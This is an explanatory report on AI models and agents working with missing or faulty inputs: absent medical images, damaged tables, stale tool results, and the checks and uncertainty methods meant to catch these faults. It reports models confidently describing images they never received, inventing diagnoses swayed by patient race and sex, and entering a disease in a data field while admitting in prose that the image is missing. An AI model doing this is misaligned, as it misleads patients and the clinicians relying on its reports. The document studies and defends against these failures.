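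Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction, common in tests of image models, to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models still gave confident descriptions 90 to 100 per cent of the time, although the instruction should have drawn attention to the missing image.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Some replies reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but invented diseases were more common overall. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

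Models acknowledged missing images more often in companies' own chat interfaces than through the APIs that other software uses. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat products have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of the difference. That line was false, but a real system could easily produce it by counting an attachment that then failed to load.

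### Why accuracy does not reveal a lost image

A model can correctly answer many test questions about images without being given the images. MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and 43.8 per cent without them, the latter based on counts from Asadi and colleagues.

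If a fault dropped the image from a random 5 per cent of such questions, GPT-5.1's overall accuracy would fall by 0.05 × 17.7, or about 0.9 percentage points. Few people would notice that, and the written explanations wouldn't reveal the fault, because they describe an image whether or not the model received one.

When the prompt stated that there was no image and asked GPT-5.1 for its best guess, the model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks the researchers compared. The researchers think the model picks up patterns in the questions more readily when it answers as though it could see the image. A developer who compared versions of a model on accuracy alone could therefore choose one that answers without disclosing that the image is missing.

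In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in open models. One of these, GLM-4.6-flash, acknowledged the missing image so rarely on three of four benchmarks that they excluded it from their main results. They suspect two causes. A model may answer from clues in the question, or its internal state may resemble that of a model that has seen an image. Better test questions would address only the first cause.

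Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained simple classifiers on the internal values of two models to recognise "mirage-like" answers among those given with the image present. On matched pairs, where guessing is right half the time, the basic linear classifiers were right in about 57 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network used. That is too low for a dependable alarm. The labels were also uncertain, because an answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave much the same one without the image. This can also happen when the model did use the image and the obvious answer was correct.

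### A diagnosis from age, sex and race

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) examines what an invented diagnosis depends on. Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan or a picture of a mole. The prompt said there was one attachment, but there was no image.

The prompt either contained no patient details or included an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or "brown"), which made 13 versions. The experiment ran each version 100 times for every combination of the three models and three kinds of image, a total of 11,700 calls. The models had to answer in JSON, and the schema allowed null as the diagnosis.

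The table shows GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for some of these patients, with the percentage of calls in which it appeared.

| Patient described in the prompt | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia, 7 | Meningioma, 1 | Benign mole, 16 |
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54 | Multiple sclerosis, 70 | Benign mole, 47 |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77 | Neurosarcoidosis, 34 | Benign mole, 43 |
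| White man, 65 | Chronic lung disease (COPD), 41 | Glioma, 63 | Melanoma, 40 |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43 | Meningioma, 58 | Melanoma, 30 |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34 | Meningioma, 38 | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58 |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and neurosarcoidosis is the same disease in the nervous system. Meningiomas and gliomas are tumours. A seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless growth on the skin.

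Describing the patient changed which disease GPT-5.4 named and made it far more likely to name one. It gave a diagnosis for 11 per cent of the missing X-rays when the patient was not described, compared with 64 per cent when the patient was described as Black, 55 per cent as white and 34 per cent as "brown".

*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18 per cent of all calls. The rate varied widely between models. The rates Vohra reports imply that GPT-5.4 produced roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses. Gemini rarely gave any diagnosis, and did so in at most about 6 per cent of calls for any single version of the prompt.

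Claude usually refused, with a few exceptions. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 calls about a mole on a 65-year-old white man, compared with 5 for a white woman of that age and none for a Black man. It diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43 of 100 calls about a 32-year-old Black man's X-ray. In one diagnosis field, it cited "demographics and classic pattern" as grounds for suspecting sarcoidosis.

Vohra measures these shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answer in common. For each possible answer, let p be its share without a patient description, q its share with one, and m the average of p and q. Then

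divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)

Without a description, Claude returned null for every mole. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it returned melanoma 94 per cent of the time and null 6 per cent, a divergence of 0.83 from the answers without a description. When Vohra reworded that prompt in three ways, the answers to the different versions diverged from one another by at most 0.08.

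One change of wording did matter for Claude, which refused all 100 times when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". A hospital that had tested Claude only with "lesion" would have concluded that it was safe. GPT-5.4 gave its most common diagnosis for a 65-year-old "brown" woman about as often with either word, in 62 per cent of calls with "mole" and 65 per cent with "lesion".

These results also limit what developers can conclude from *PhantomFill* about escape values. GPT-5.5 used them in every *PhantomFill* trial, but GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in about half of the calls here, although it could have returned null in all of them. The models, questions and prompts all differ, so the comparison doesn't show which difference led to the different results.

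### When the prose and the data field disagree

Vohra's schema had a text field for the model's reasoning as well as a field for the diagnosis. For the 65-year-old white man with a mole, Claude often filled them inconsistently:

| | Reasoning admits that the image is missing | Reasoning does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis field names a disease | 62 | 32 |
| Diagnosis field is null | 6 | 0 |

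In 62 of the 94 invented diagnoses, Claude disclosed the problem in prose but still entered a disease. Someone who read only the reasoning would count 68 of the 100 records as refusals, while a hospital database that stored only the diagnosis field would receive 94 diseases. Some entries contained a qualifier such as "pending dermoscopy" (an examination with a skin microscope), but a program that searches the field for "melanoma" would ignore it.

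This inconsistency was far from universal. GPT-5.4 named a disease in 77 of 100 calls for a young Black man's X-ray and never mentioned the missing image in those records. In its skin-mole records for the older "brown" woman, the prose and the data field conflicted in only 3 per cent of calls.

The order of the fields may have contributed. Vohra lists the diagnosis before the findings and the reasoning. If Claude wrote them in that order, it had already given a diagnosis when it wrote that there was no image, and a language model can't go back to change an earlier field. Vohra did not test a different order. Claude also ran without extended reasoning, because Anthropic's method of enforcing a schema turned it off.

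The schema had another field in which the model had to state whether an image was present. Vohra suggests a rule that forces the diagnosis to be null whenever that field is false. This rule would have blocked none of the invented diagnoses, because no model entered "false" and also named a disease in any of the 11,700 records. For the white man's mole, Claude entered "true" in all 100 records, even when its reasoning included the fact that the image was missing. The rule could work if the software that handles the upload filled in the field instead, as in the repaired ticket schema.

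The main limit on these results is that the prompts said an image was attached, so a model had to contradict the prompt to report that the image was missing. A prompt that didn't mention an attachment would probably lead to fewer invented findings. Neither Vohra nor Asadi and colleagues measured how often images go missing in real clinics, so their rates can't be used to estimate how many patients receive a false diagnosis.

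### Could the guesses reflect real prevalence?

Disease rates do vary with age, sex and race. Melanoma is more common among older white men than in most other groups, and sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States. A model that names these diseases for patients in these groups may have learned accurate statistics. Vohra accepts that the experiment can't distinguish this from bias in the training data.

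But a disease can be unusually common in a group and still be an unlikely diagnosis for any one member. Sapio cites the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 turns into melanoma. Moles that people photograph for a diagnosis are more worrying than average, but far fewer than 94 per cent of them are melanomas. Sapio also reports that the United States has fewer than 200,000 cases of sarcoidosis at any time, or about 6 per 10,000 people. Even in a group with ten times that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 people would have it. A model that reported the most likely finding for each group would usually return a benign mole or a normal X-ray.

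Prevalence also doesn't explain why Claude behaves differently when the patient uses the word "lesion" instead of "mole", because the statistics for older white men are the same either way.

A diagnosis that doesn't disclose that the image was missing would mislead its reader even if it were a well-calibrated guess. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of melanoma at 1 per cent because of the patient's age, sex and race. If a real reading of the image then made melanoma ten times as likely relative to the alternatives, the odds would go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. But if the model based its diagnosis only on the patient's age, sex and race, the chance is still 1 per cent, and a doctor who raises it counts the same facts twice.

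A model could report such a guess honestly by leaving the diagnosis null and giving the group's statistics in a separate field, labelled as such. Claude's 62 conflicting records fell short of this because Claude put the admission in one field and the disease in another.

### Developers' own tests for missing input

Some developers now run tests of this kind before releasing a model. In its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), OpenAI reports asking models questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. It classed 9 per cent of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 87 per cent for its earlier model o3. When web-browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11 and 61 per cent.

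OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for these situations by removing important content from users' requests, disabling tools or making them return errors, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The improvement shows that training can change this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about situations that the training didn't cover. Asadi and colleagues later included GPT-5 among the models that described missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. They asked about photographs, scans and handwriting as well as diagrams, and counted any confident description as a failure. The two rates therefore measure different things, and 9 per cent is not an upper limit for GPT-5 in general.

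Progress has not been steady either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 96.6 per cent on the part based on doctors' consensus, up from 94.5 for GPT-5.2. Yet OpenAI lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing among the new model's main weaknesses. GPT-5.4 also invented most of the diagnoses in Vohra's experiment, although that experiment used single prompts, not conversations.

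*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests with two sets of 500 prompts. One set requires tools that the model doesn't have. The other refers to absent attachments or contains placeholders that nobody filled in. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8 per cent of the first set and 93.8 per cent of the second. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 89.5 and 91.8 per cent. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, the model that made up crowds' reactions for Usman, but this is a general claim, not a result for required fields.

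Vohra tested the same model, Opus 4.7, so the two sets of results can be compared. Anthropic's figure implies that the model invented content for about 8 per cent of prompts with missing context. In Vohra's experiment, it invented a diagnosis in about 4 per cent of its 3,900 calls. More than half of those diagnoses came from a single version of the prompt, in which a 65-year-old white man asked about a mole.

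## How AI agents analyse incomplete and faulty records

An AI agent is a language model that can run code, query databases or place orders, read the results and choose its next action. Given a file and a question about average income, an agent might open the file, look at the first few rows, write code that averages the income column and report the result. A faulty value can pass through all these steps without causing an error message.

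### From a file to a wrong average

Suppose a file lists five people's monthly incomes as 2,000, 2,400, blank, 9999 and 2,800, where 9999 is a placeholder code. The three real incomes average 2,400, but the average an agent reports depends on how its code treats the blank and the 9999.

| What the agent's code does | Reported average ($) |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the blank and the 9999 | 2,400 |
| Skips the blank but counts 9999 as an income | 4,300 |
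| Turns the blank into 0 and counts 9999 as an income | 3,440 |
| Leaves out the blank and the 9999, but loses the first person | 2,600 |

The last error can happen when an export drops the header row. Pandas, a Python library that agents commonly use, reads the first line of a file as column names by default, so the first person's income becomes a column name. If the agent then renames the columns "person" and "income", it deletes the only sign of the mistake.

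These errors are harder to notice in a large file. If 1 per cent of 5,000 entries were 9999 and the rest averaged 2,400, the agent would report an average of 2,476, and few readers would question it.

### Google's RADAR benchmark

Google researchers released a test of this problem in June 2025. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, recruited 12 data experts, who supplied real tables, cleaned them and wrote questions about them. This produced 53 tasks. The team then wrote 260 short programs that insert faults of five kinds:

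- **missing data**, such as an empty cell
- **bad values**, such as -1, 9999 or "TEST"
- **outliers**, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- **inconsistent formatting**, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- **inconsistent logic**, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts

Varying the size of the tables produced 2,980 table-question pairs. Each fault affects at most 10 per cent of the rows, and code that ignores the fault returns a wrong answer or no answer.

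The program that inserts a fault also produces a repaired table, from which the benchmark computes the correct answer. The repaired table restores a lost value if other fields determine it, and otherwise omits the row. Suppose two people have body mass indexes (BMIs) of 20 and 22, and a third has a blank BMI but weighs 108 kg and is 2 metres tall. The third person's BMI is 108 / 2² = 27, so the correct average is 23. An agent that drops the incomplete row reports 21 and gets no credit.

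The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for four of the nine models or model settings that Gu and colleagues tested. All of them could run Python code.

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
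| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about clean tables correctly, but its accuracy on faulty tables was between 41 and 83 per cent. These scores are dated, because newer models have replaced all four that were tested. They are also imprecise, because each is based on about 50 questions. For o4-mini's score of 54.7 per cent on bad values, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 41 to 68 per cent.

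The models' instructions gave a general warning by listing all five kinds of fault. Running code helped the models calculate but also made it easy to apply a routine repair, such as deleting every row with a gap. With code, o4-mini correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions that required dropping a row, but only 44.8 per cent of those that required working out a value from other cells. The benchmark accepts only one repair for each fault, so some answers marked wrong may have come from other defensible repairs.

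### Whether newer models look for faults

In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Microsoft researchers Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested two 2026 models on damaged tables, with and without a warning. They altered 316 tables from an existing question-and-answer dataset to create 506 test cases, keeping the original questions and answers. In some tables they replaced a 5 with an S, swapped decimal points and commas, or labelled a weight in cubic centimetres. In others they moved a column down so that its values sat beside the wrong records. A person could still work out the original answer in every case.

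The table gives accuracy, in per cent, when the models received the table as text and could run code.

| Model | Original tables | Damaged tables, no warning | Damaged tables, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

The warning recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss and nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's, so both models could handle many faults they had overlooked without it. Seeing the whole table mattered less than the warning. Without a warning, GPT-5.4 scored 64.6 per cent when it received only a file to open with code, almost the same as when the table was in its prompt.

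The hardest fault was a column whose values had shifted down. Even the best configuration, Opus 4.6 with text and code, answered only 57 per cent of the questions involving this fault correctly. Every value in such a column may be real, so checking values one at a time won't reveal the problem.

Dutta and colleagues also trained small models to inspect tables before answering. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, improved from 30 to 39 per cent on damaged tables and from 33 to 56 per cent on undamaged ones, so it may have learned more about answering table questions in general than about finding faults.

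Newer models do well when the question is about the fault itself. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted problems in public tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify them, for example by finding which category label really meant "missing". The models were right 83.8 per cent of the time on average, with individual scores from 77.6 to 86.8 per cent. But asking which label means "missing" tells the model that one of them does, while a question about an average fare gives no such hint. The *SleuthBench* score therefore measures how well models find faults when asked to, and doesn't show whether they would look for faults unprompted.

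A partial rerun of Google's benchmark provides more direct evidence about that habit. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to list the rows whose faults could affect the answer. They then moved those rows around the table without changing the correct answer. The results table shows how often each model found all of these rows when it read the data without running code.

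| Model | Faulty rows near the top (%) | Faulty rows near the bottom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 72.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 59.4 |

Scattering the faulty rows instead of keeping them close together lowered the rates by 8 to 16 percentage points. A check that examined every row equally well would give the same result regardless of the rows' order. Running code reduced the effect of position but did not remove it.

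### Knowing where a fault is

After finding a fault, a model still has to decide what to do about it. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same models 154 tables in three forms: the original, a copy with each relevant fault marked, and a copy that reviewers had repaired. For the marked copy, they told the models to correct a value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to leave out the row.

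Marking the faults changed accuracy so little that the differences could be due to chance. With code, accuracy on the repaired tables was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher than on the marked ones. In the income file, for example, the agent would know from a mark that the 9999 was wrong, but it would still have to decide whether to drop that person or calculate the income from another column, such as annual salary.

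Some of that large gain may come from the scoring, because a model given a repaired table can also see which repair the benchmark expects. Even so, the gain suggests that a tool that only finds errors would help less than one might expect.

Zhang and colleagues then combined both steps in a method that has a model inspect several copies of a table, each with its rows in a different random order. The method merges the lists of suspected faults and gives explicit guidance on verifying and handling each one. Across five models, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points over an ordinary code-running agent, and the gain was statistically clear for four of them. The method requires extra model calls for every question.

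### Stale, contradictory and empty tool results

Agents also get data from other software tools, such as a search service or a company database. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested what happens when a tool returns bad data. They ran each agent with working tools, recorded every tool result, and replayed the run with one result changed, so they could trace any difference between the runs to that change.

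The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of fault, with ten scenarios each. Four are kinds of malicious content, such as hidden instructions. The table covers the other eight and shows how many of the ten scenarios the five agents passed on average. To pass, an agent generally had to recognise the problem instead of treating the result as reliable.

| What the tool returned | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|
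| Nothing before the time limit | 8.6 |
| A server error | 9.4 |
| A refusal of permission | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing fields | 10.0 |
| Stale data | 5.0 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 |
| An answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| An empty result with no error | 4.2 |

The agents usually noticed a failure that came with an error message, but they did much worse when a failed tool returned something that looked normal. An empty result can be especially misleading, because "no records found" may mean there are none or that the search failed.

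In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent population figure for India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. Three agents presented this figure as current, although the result included a field giving the year. DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out that the figure was old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure.

Mazumder and Lia tried several repairs on the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Automatically repeating failed requests raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. This did not help with stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3, because asking again returns the same old value. A change that small means little, since even without any repair the same agent passed 8 of 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 of 10 in the repair experiment.

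Three of the four models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers wrote the stale, contradictory and empty scenarios themselves. They advise treating the models' weakness on such data as a hypothesis. Even so, the model with the best overall score, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed only 29 of the 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results.

### Old prices with the date removed

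The population figure came with its year, so an attentive agent could have caught the problem. *SARC-DQ*, a working paper by Besanson (July 2026), examines faults that an agent cannot see. Many business records have metadata, which is information about the record, such as its source or when it was last updated. If software passes on only the price, the agent cannot tell whether it is from four months ago or this morning.

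Besanson gave agents a simulated stock-ordering task in which the best quantity depends on the purchase price. An invented example shows how an old price causes a loss. A shop sells an item for $10 and has to throw away unsold stock, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The best order covers a share of that range equal to

(selling price − purchase price) / selling price

At $8 per item, the shop should order 200. If its records still show an old price of $5, the agent orders 500 and the shop pays $8 for each.

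| Demand | Profit if the agent orders 200 | Profit if the agent orders 500 | Loss from the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $400 | −$1,000 | $1,400 |
| 450 | $400 | $500 | −$100 |
| Average over all demand | $200 | −$250 | $450 |

Besanson measures loss in the same way, by comparing the agent's order with the one it would have placed at the true price, under the same demand:

loss = cost of the order at the recorded price − cost of the order at the true price

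A wrong order can turn out well by luck, as in the second row, so single results say little and the average matters.

The experiment compared four Claude models whose prices differ by a factor of about 15. When the data had faults that the metadata was supposed to reveal, such as stale prices, the cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, placed orders with a material loss 60 per cent of the time, and the most expensive, Fable 5, did so 62 per cent of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance (95 per cent interval −5.5 to 8.0 percentage points). None of the models ever flagged a problem with the data.

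This is weaker evidence about model ability than it may seem. The instructions gave the agents a formula for ordering, and nothing in their input distinguished an old price from a new one, so any agent that followed the formula would place nearly the same order. A simple calculation with no language model predicted the agents' rates of wrong orders to within 1.5 percentage points on average. Because the agents had no dates for the prices, the experiment doesn't show whether better models are more likely to notice a date when they have one.

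In a pilot, an agent without the formula barely reacted to prices, so old prices never led it to a materially worse order. Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield". Making the agent better at its job also made it more vulnerable to bad data.

### A gate before the order

Besanson's remedy is a gate, a program that checks a record and its metadata just before the agent acts. The gate applies fixed rules, such as a maximum age for prices, and never changes the original record. If a record fails, the gate can block the order, pass it to a person, or substitute an approved value from a separate store.

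The table compares the gate with a checker that is given only the contents of the record. Each figure is the percentage detected out of 100 faulty cases.

| Fault | Contents-only checker | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price | 0 | 100 |
| Change in the record's format | 0 | 100 |
| Missing required field | 72 | 100 |
| Outdated record alongside the current one | 100 | 100 |
| Two sources that disagree | 100 | 100 |
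| Duplicate supplier with conflicting terms | 0 | 0 |
| Change of unit without notice | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but plausible outlier | 0 | 0 |

The gate caught every stale price because it had the date and a rule for checking it. It had no rule for plausible outliers or changes of unit. A supplier might, for example, start quoting per box instead of per item, while the record still shows only a number.

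Besanson predicted that the gate would recover at least 80 per cent of the money lost to all eight faults, but it recovered none. Changes of unit accounted for 83 per cent of the recoverable loss. Without them, the gate would have recovered about 62 per cent.

For stale prices, the gate reduced the average loss from $134 to about zero. But the 95 per cent interval for the $134 loss runs from −$32 to $305, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that stale prices cost money on average. The study has one author and tests models from one company on one simulated task. Its detection results are more convincing than its estimates of money saved.

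### Checks while the analysis runs

A gate checks the data before an agent acts, while other software checks the agent's calculations as it makes them. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such software in *Fail Loudly*. They named it RADAR, which is also the name of a separate Google benchmark, so this section calls it "the Fail Loudly system".

The agent has to declare which tables each operation uses, and the system compares the operation with what it has recorded about those tables. Three of its checks work as follows:

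- **Filters.** If the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States", but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the request and returns the list. If it has seen only part of the column, it allows the request, because the value may appear further down.
- **Joins.** If the agent combines two top-five rankings without saying how to match their rows, the result has 25 rows, one for every possible pair. The system rejects the operation and asks for a matching rule.
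- **Empty results.** If a filter or join returns no rows, the system shows the agent the values involved. The agent decides whether the empty result is correct.

Yan and colleagues compared their system on 1,054 data-analysis tasks with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its own plans. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
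| Fail Loudly, complete | 289 |
| Fail Loudly without runtime checks | 377 |
| Fail Loudly without its detailed search of the source files | 409 |

The whole system reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. Adding the runtime checks to the rest of the system cut them from 377 to 289. The detailed search, which shows the agent relevant file contents and where they came from, had a larger effect. Failures to deliver an answer also fell, from 84 to 24, so the system didn't reduce silent errors by answering less often.

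The checks worked best on errors that a program can define. Mistakes in combining or reshaping tables fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered answers. Cases of choosing the wrong data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. Software can detect that a join has no matching rule, but not easily that the user meant the financial year instead of the calendar year. The complete system still gave a silent wrong answer in 27 per cent of tasks.

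*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a simpler monitor that checks for sudden changes in the number of rows or the share of blanks. It uses fixed thresholds and no extra model calls, so it takes little compute. It could detect a filter that removes 95 per cent of a table, but not the 9999 in the income file, which changes neither the number of rows nor the number of blanks.

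Checking only the final answer can miss faulty calculations. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 100 database questions under three sets of instructions. It answered 20, 22 and 24 correctly, but 11, 13 and 11 of those correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts may give the right answer now but a wrong one after the next database update. The checks compared each query with a reference version, so they may also have failed some valid queries that used a different method.

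### Matching the remedy to the cause

Agents may miss a fault because they don't look for it or because their input lacks the evidence. One test is whether a careful person with the same input could have found the fault. Such a person could have found the faults in most of the damaged tables and in the 2011 census figure, but not in the undated price. Warnings and repeated inspection can help only when the input contains the evidence; otherwise, the agent needs more information.

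Showing agents the date may not be enough. Besanson didn't test this, but three of the five agents in the population example ignored a year that they could see. If an organisation can state a rule, such as "never order on a price more than 30 days old", a program is likely to apply it more reliably than a model. Such a gate depends on good metadata, however. When Besanson deliberately damaged the metadata, detection of the faults that the gate covered fell from 83 to 67 per cent, and stale prices became especially hard to catch.

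The table applies this reasoning to faults from this section.

| Fault | Could the agent have found it? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 9999 in an income column | Yes, by listing unusual or frequent values | A list of known placeholder codes, applied before any calculation |
| First record lost with the header row | Yes, from the odd column names | A comparison with the number of records in the source |
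| Old price with no date | No | A gate that reads the date, or a date field in the agent's input |
| Price per box recorded as a price per item | No, if the record gives no unit | A required unit field, or a comparison with a recent invoice |
| Known fault with several possible repairs | Yes, but finding it doesn't settle the repair | A written rule for that field, or a person's decision |

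## Whether a model's uncertainty grows as information is removed

The agents in the previous section returned answers in much the same form whether or not their data were sound. A measure of uncertainty, such as a range or a probability, could alert readers to the problem, but only if it shows more uncertainty when information is missing. Statisticians already expect this of multiple imputation, and the same standard can apply to other methods.

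### Rubin's variance formula

Suppose an analyst uses multiple imputation to estimate the average hospital stay for a group of patients, and three filled-in copies of the data give estimates of 10, 14 and 18 days. Each estimate also has a variance of 4 because the group is only a sample, and it would have that variance even with no blanks. Rubin's formula combines the two sources of uncertainty:

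T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

The total variance is T = U + (1 + 1/m)B, where U is the average variance within the copies, B is the variance between their estimates, and m is the number of copies. The three estimates average 14, so B = (16 + 0 + 16) / 2 = 16. With U = 4, T = 4 + (4/3) × 16, or about 25.3. The 1/m allows for the chance error in averaging only three copies.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or about 5 days. An analyst who filled the blanks only once would have no B to add and would report a standard error of 2 days.

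If the recorded fields narrowed down the missing values better, the three estimates might be 13, 14 and 15. B would then be 1, and T would be about 5.3. With no blanks, B is 0 and T is 4. Any model can be judged by whether its output becomes more uncertain when it has less information.

The criterion holds on average, not for every record. For an outcome Y and a piece of information X,

average variance of Y given X = variance of Y − variance of the predictions from X

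The last term can't be negative, so learning X never increases the uncertainty on average, though a single surprising value of X can increase it. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure that a patient is healthy may be only 50 per cent sure after an odd test result. If that result were missing, the doctor would be right to remain 95 per cent sure.

People with missing values are not always harder to predict. At the hospital described in earlier sections, untested patients rarely fell ill, so a model could be more certain about a patient whose test result was missing. A fair test removes information from the same set of records and compares the model's average uncertainty before and after.

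### Ranges that are right on average

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction. In the simplest version, a developer sets aside some records with known outcomes, called calibration records, and measures the model's error on each. With 99 such records, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin on either side of every new prediction. When a new record's error is ranked with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the margin.

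Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that this guarantee still holds after imputation, whatever the missing-data mechanism, if the imputation method treats all records alike. But the 90 per cent is an average over all records, so the ranges can be much too narrow for records with certain patterns of missing values.

For example, suppose an outcome equals twice the value of one field plus random noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and a variance of 1. If the field is recorded, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1. If the field is blank and the model substitutes its mean, the error variance is 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. The table shows what happens when the field is blank in 100 of 1,000 records, chosen at random, and every prediction gets the same margin of error.

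| Records | Margin needed for 90 per cent | Outcomes within the shared margin of 1.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with the field recorded | 1.64 | 841 (93 per cent) |
| 100 with the field blank | 3.68 | 59 (59 per cent) |
| All 1,000 | | 900 (90 per cent) |

*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a simulation with ten fields. Imputation followed by ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.6 per cent of outcomes overall, but only 61.8 per cent for the worst pattern of missing fields.

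### Matching the blanks

Zaffran and colleagues propose correcting this by giving the calibration records the same blanks as the new record. Before predicting for someone with no blood result, the program deletes the blood results from the calibration records, fills them in by the usual method and then measures the errors. In the example above, those errors would have a standard deviation of 2.24, so the margin would widen to the required 3.68.

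Calibration records may already have blanks that the new record doesn't. "Exact masking" discards these records, which can leave too few to work with. "Nested masking" keeps them, but its ranges tend to be too wide because, once masked, these records have more blanks than the new one.

The proofs for both versions require values to be missing completely at random. Deleting a tested patient's blood result doesn't make that patient resemble an untested one, because doctors chose whom to test for a reason.

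Fan, Park and colleagues therefore fill in the calibration records, apply the new record's blanks and then weight each record:

weight = frequency among real records with those blanks / frequency among the artificially blanked records

With exact weights, the guarantee holds for each pattern under any missing-data mechanism. In practice a classifier has to estimate the weights, and its errors can reduce coverage. In a simulation with 100 fields, the weighted ranges covered about 88 per cent of outcomes. Coverage was 91 per cent for a variant that uses the weights to choose which calibration records to keep. In the ten-field simulation, matching the blanks appears to account for most of the improvement, because coverage for the worst pattern was already about 89 per cent without weighting.

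Rare patterns of missing data remain difficult. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids imputation by combining the outputs of decision trees with indicators of which fields are blank. One version guarantees 90 per cent coverage among all records in which a chosen field is blank, and another guarantees it for each pattern that occurs in the calibration data. The guarantee is only approximate for patterns absent from that data.

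The method was tested on 2,331 intensive-care stays with 50 patterns of missing values, predicting the length of each stay. Averaged over the patterns, coverage fell short of 90 per cent by less than half a percentage point. But it was below 85 per cent for a few patterns that were rare in the calibration data, so the average again did not show the worst cases.

These guarantees also assume that new records come from the same process as the calibration records, so they no longer hold if a laboratory feed fails after deployment.

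### Ten answers to one question

Language models usually return text without an uncertainty range. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, suggests asking the same question several times and treating each answer like an estimate from one completed copy of a dataset. The spread among the answers then serves as B, the between-imputation variance, in Rubin's formula.

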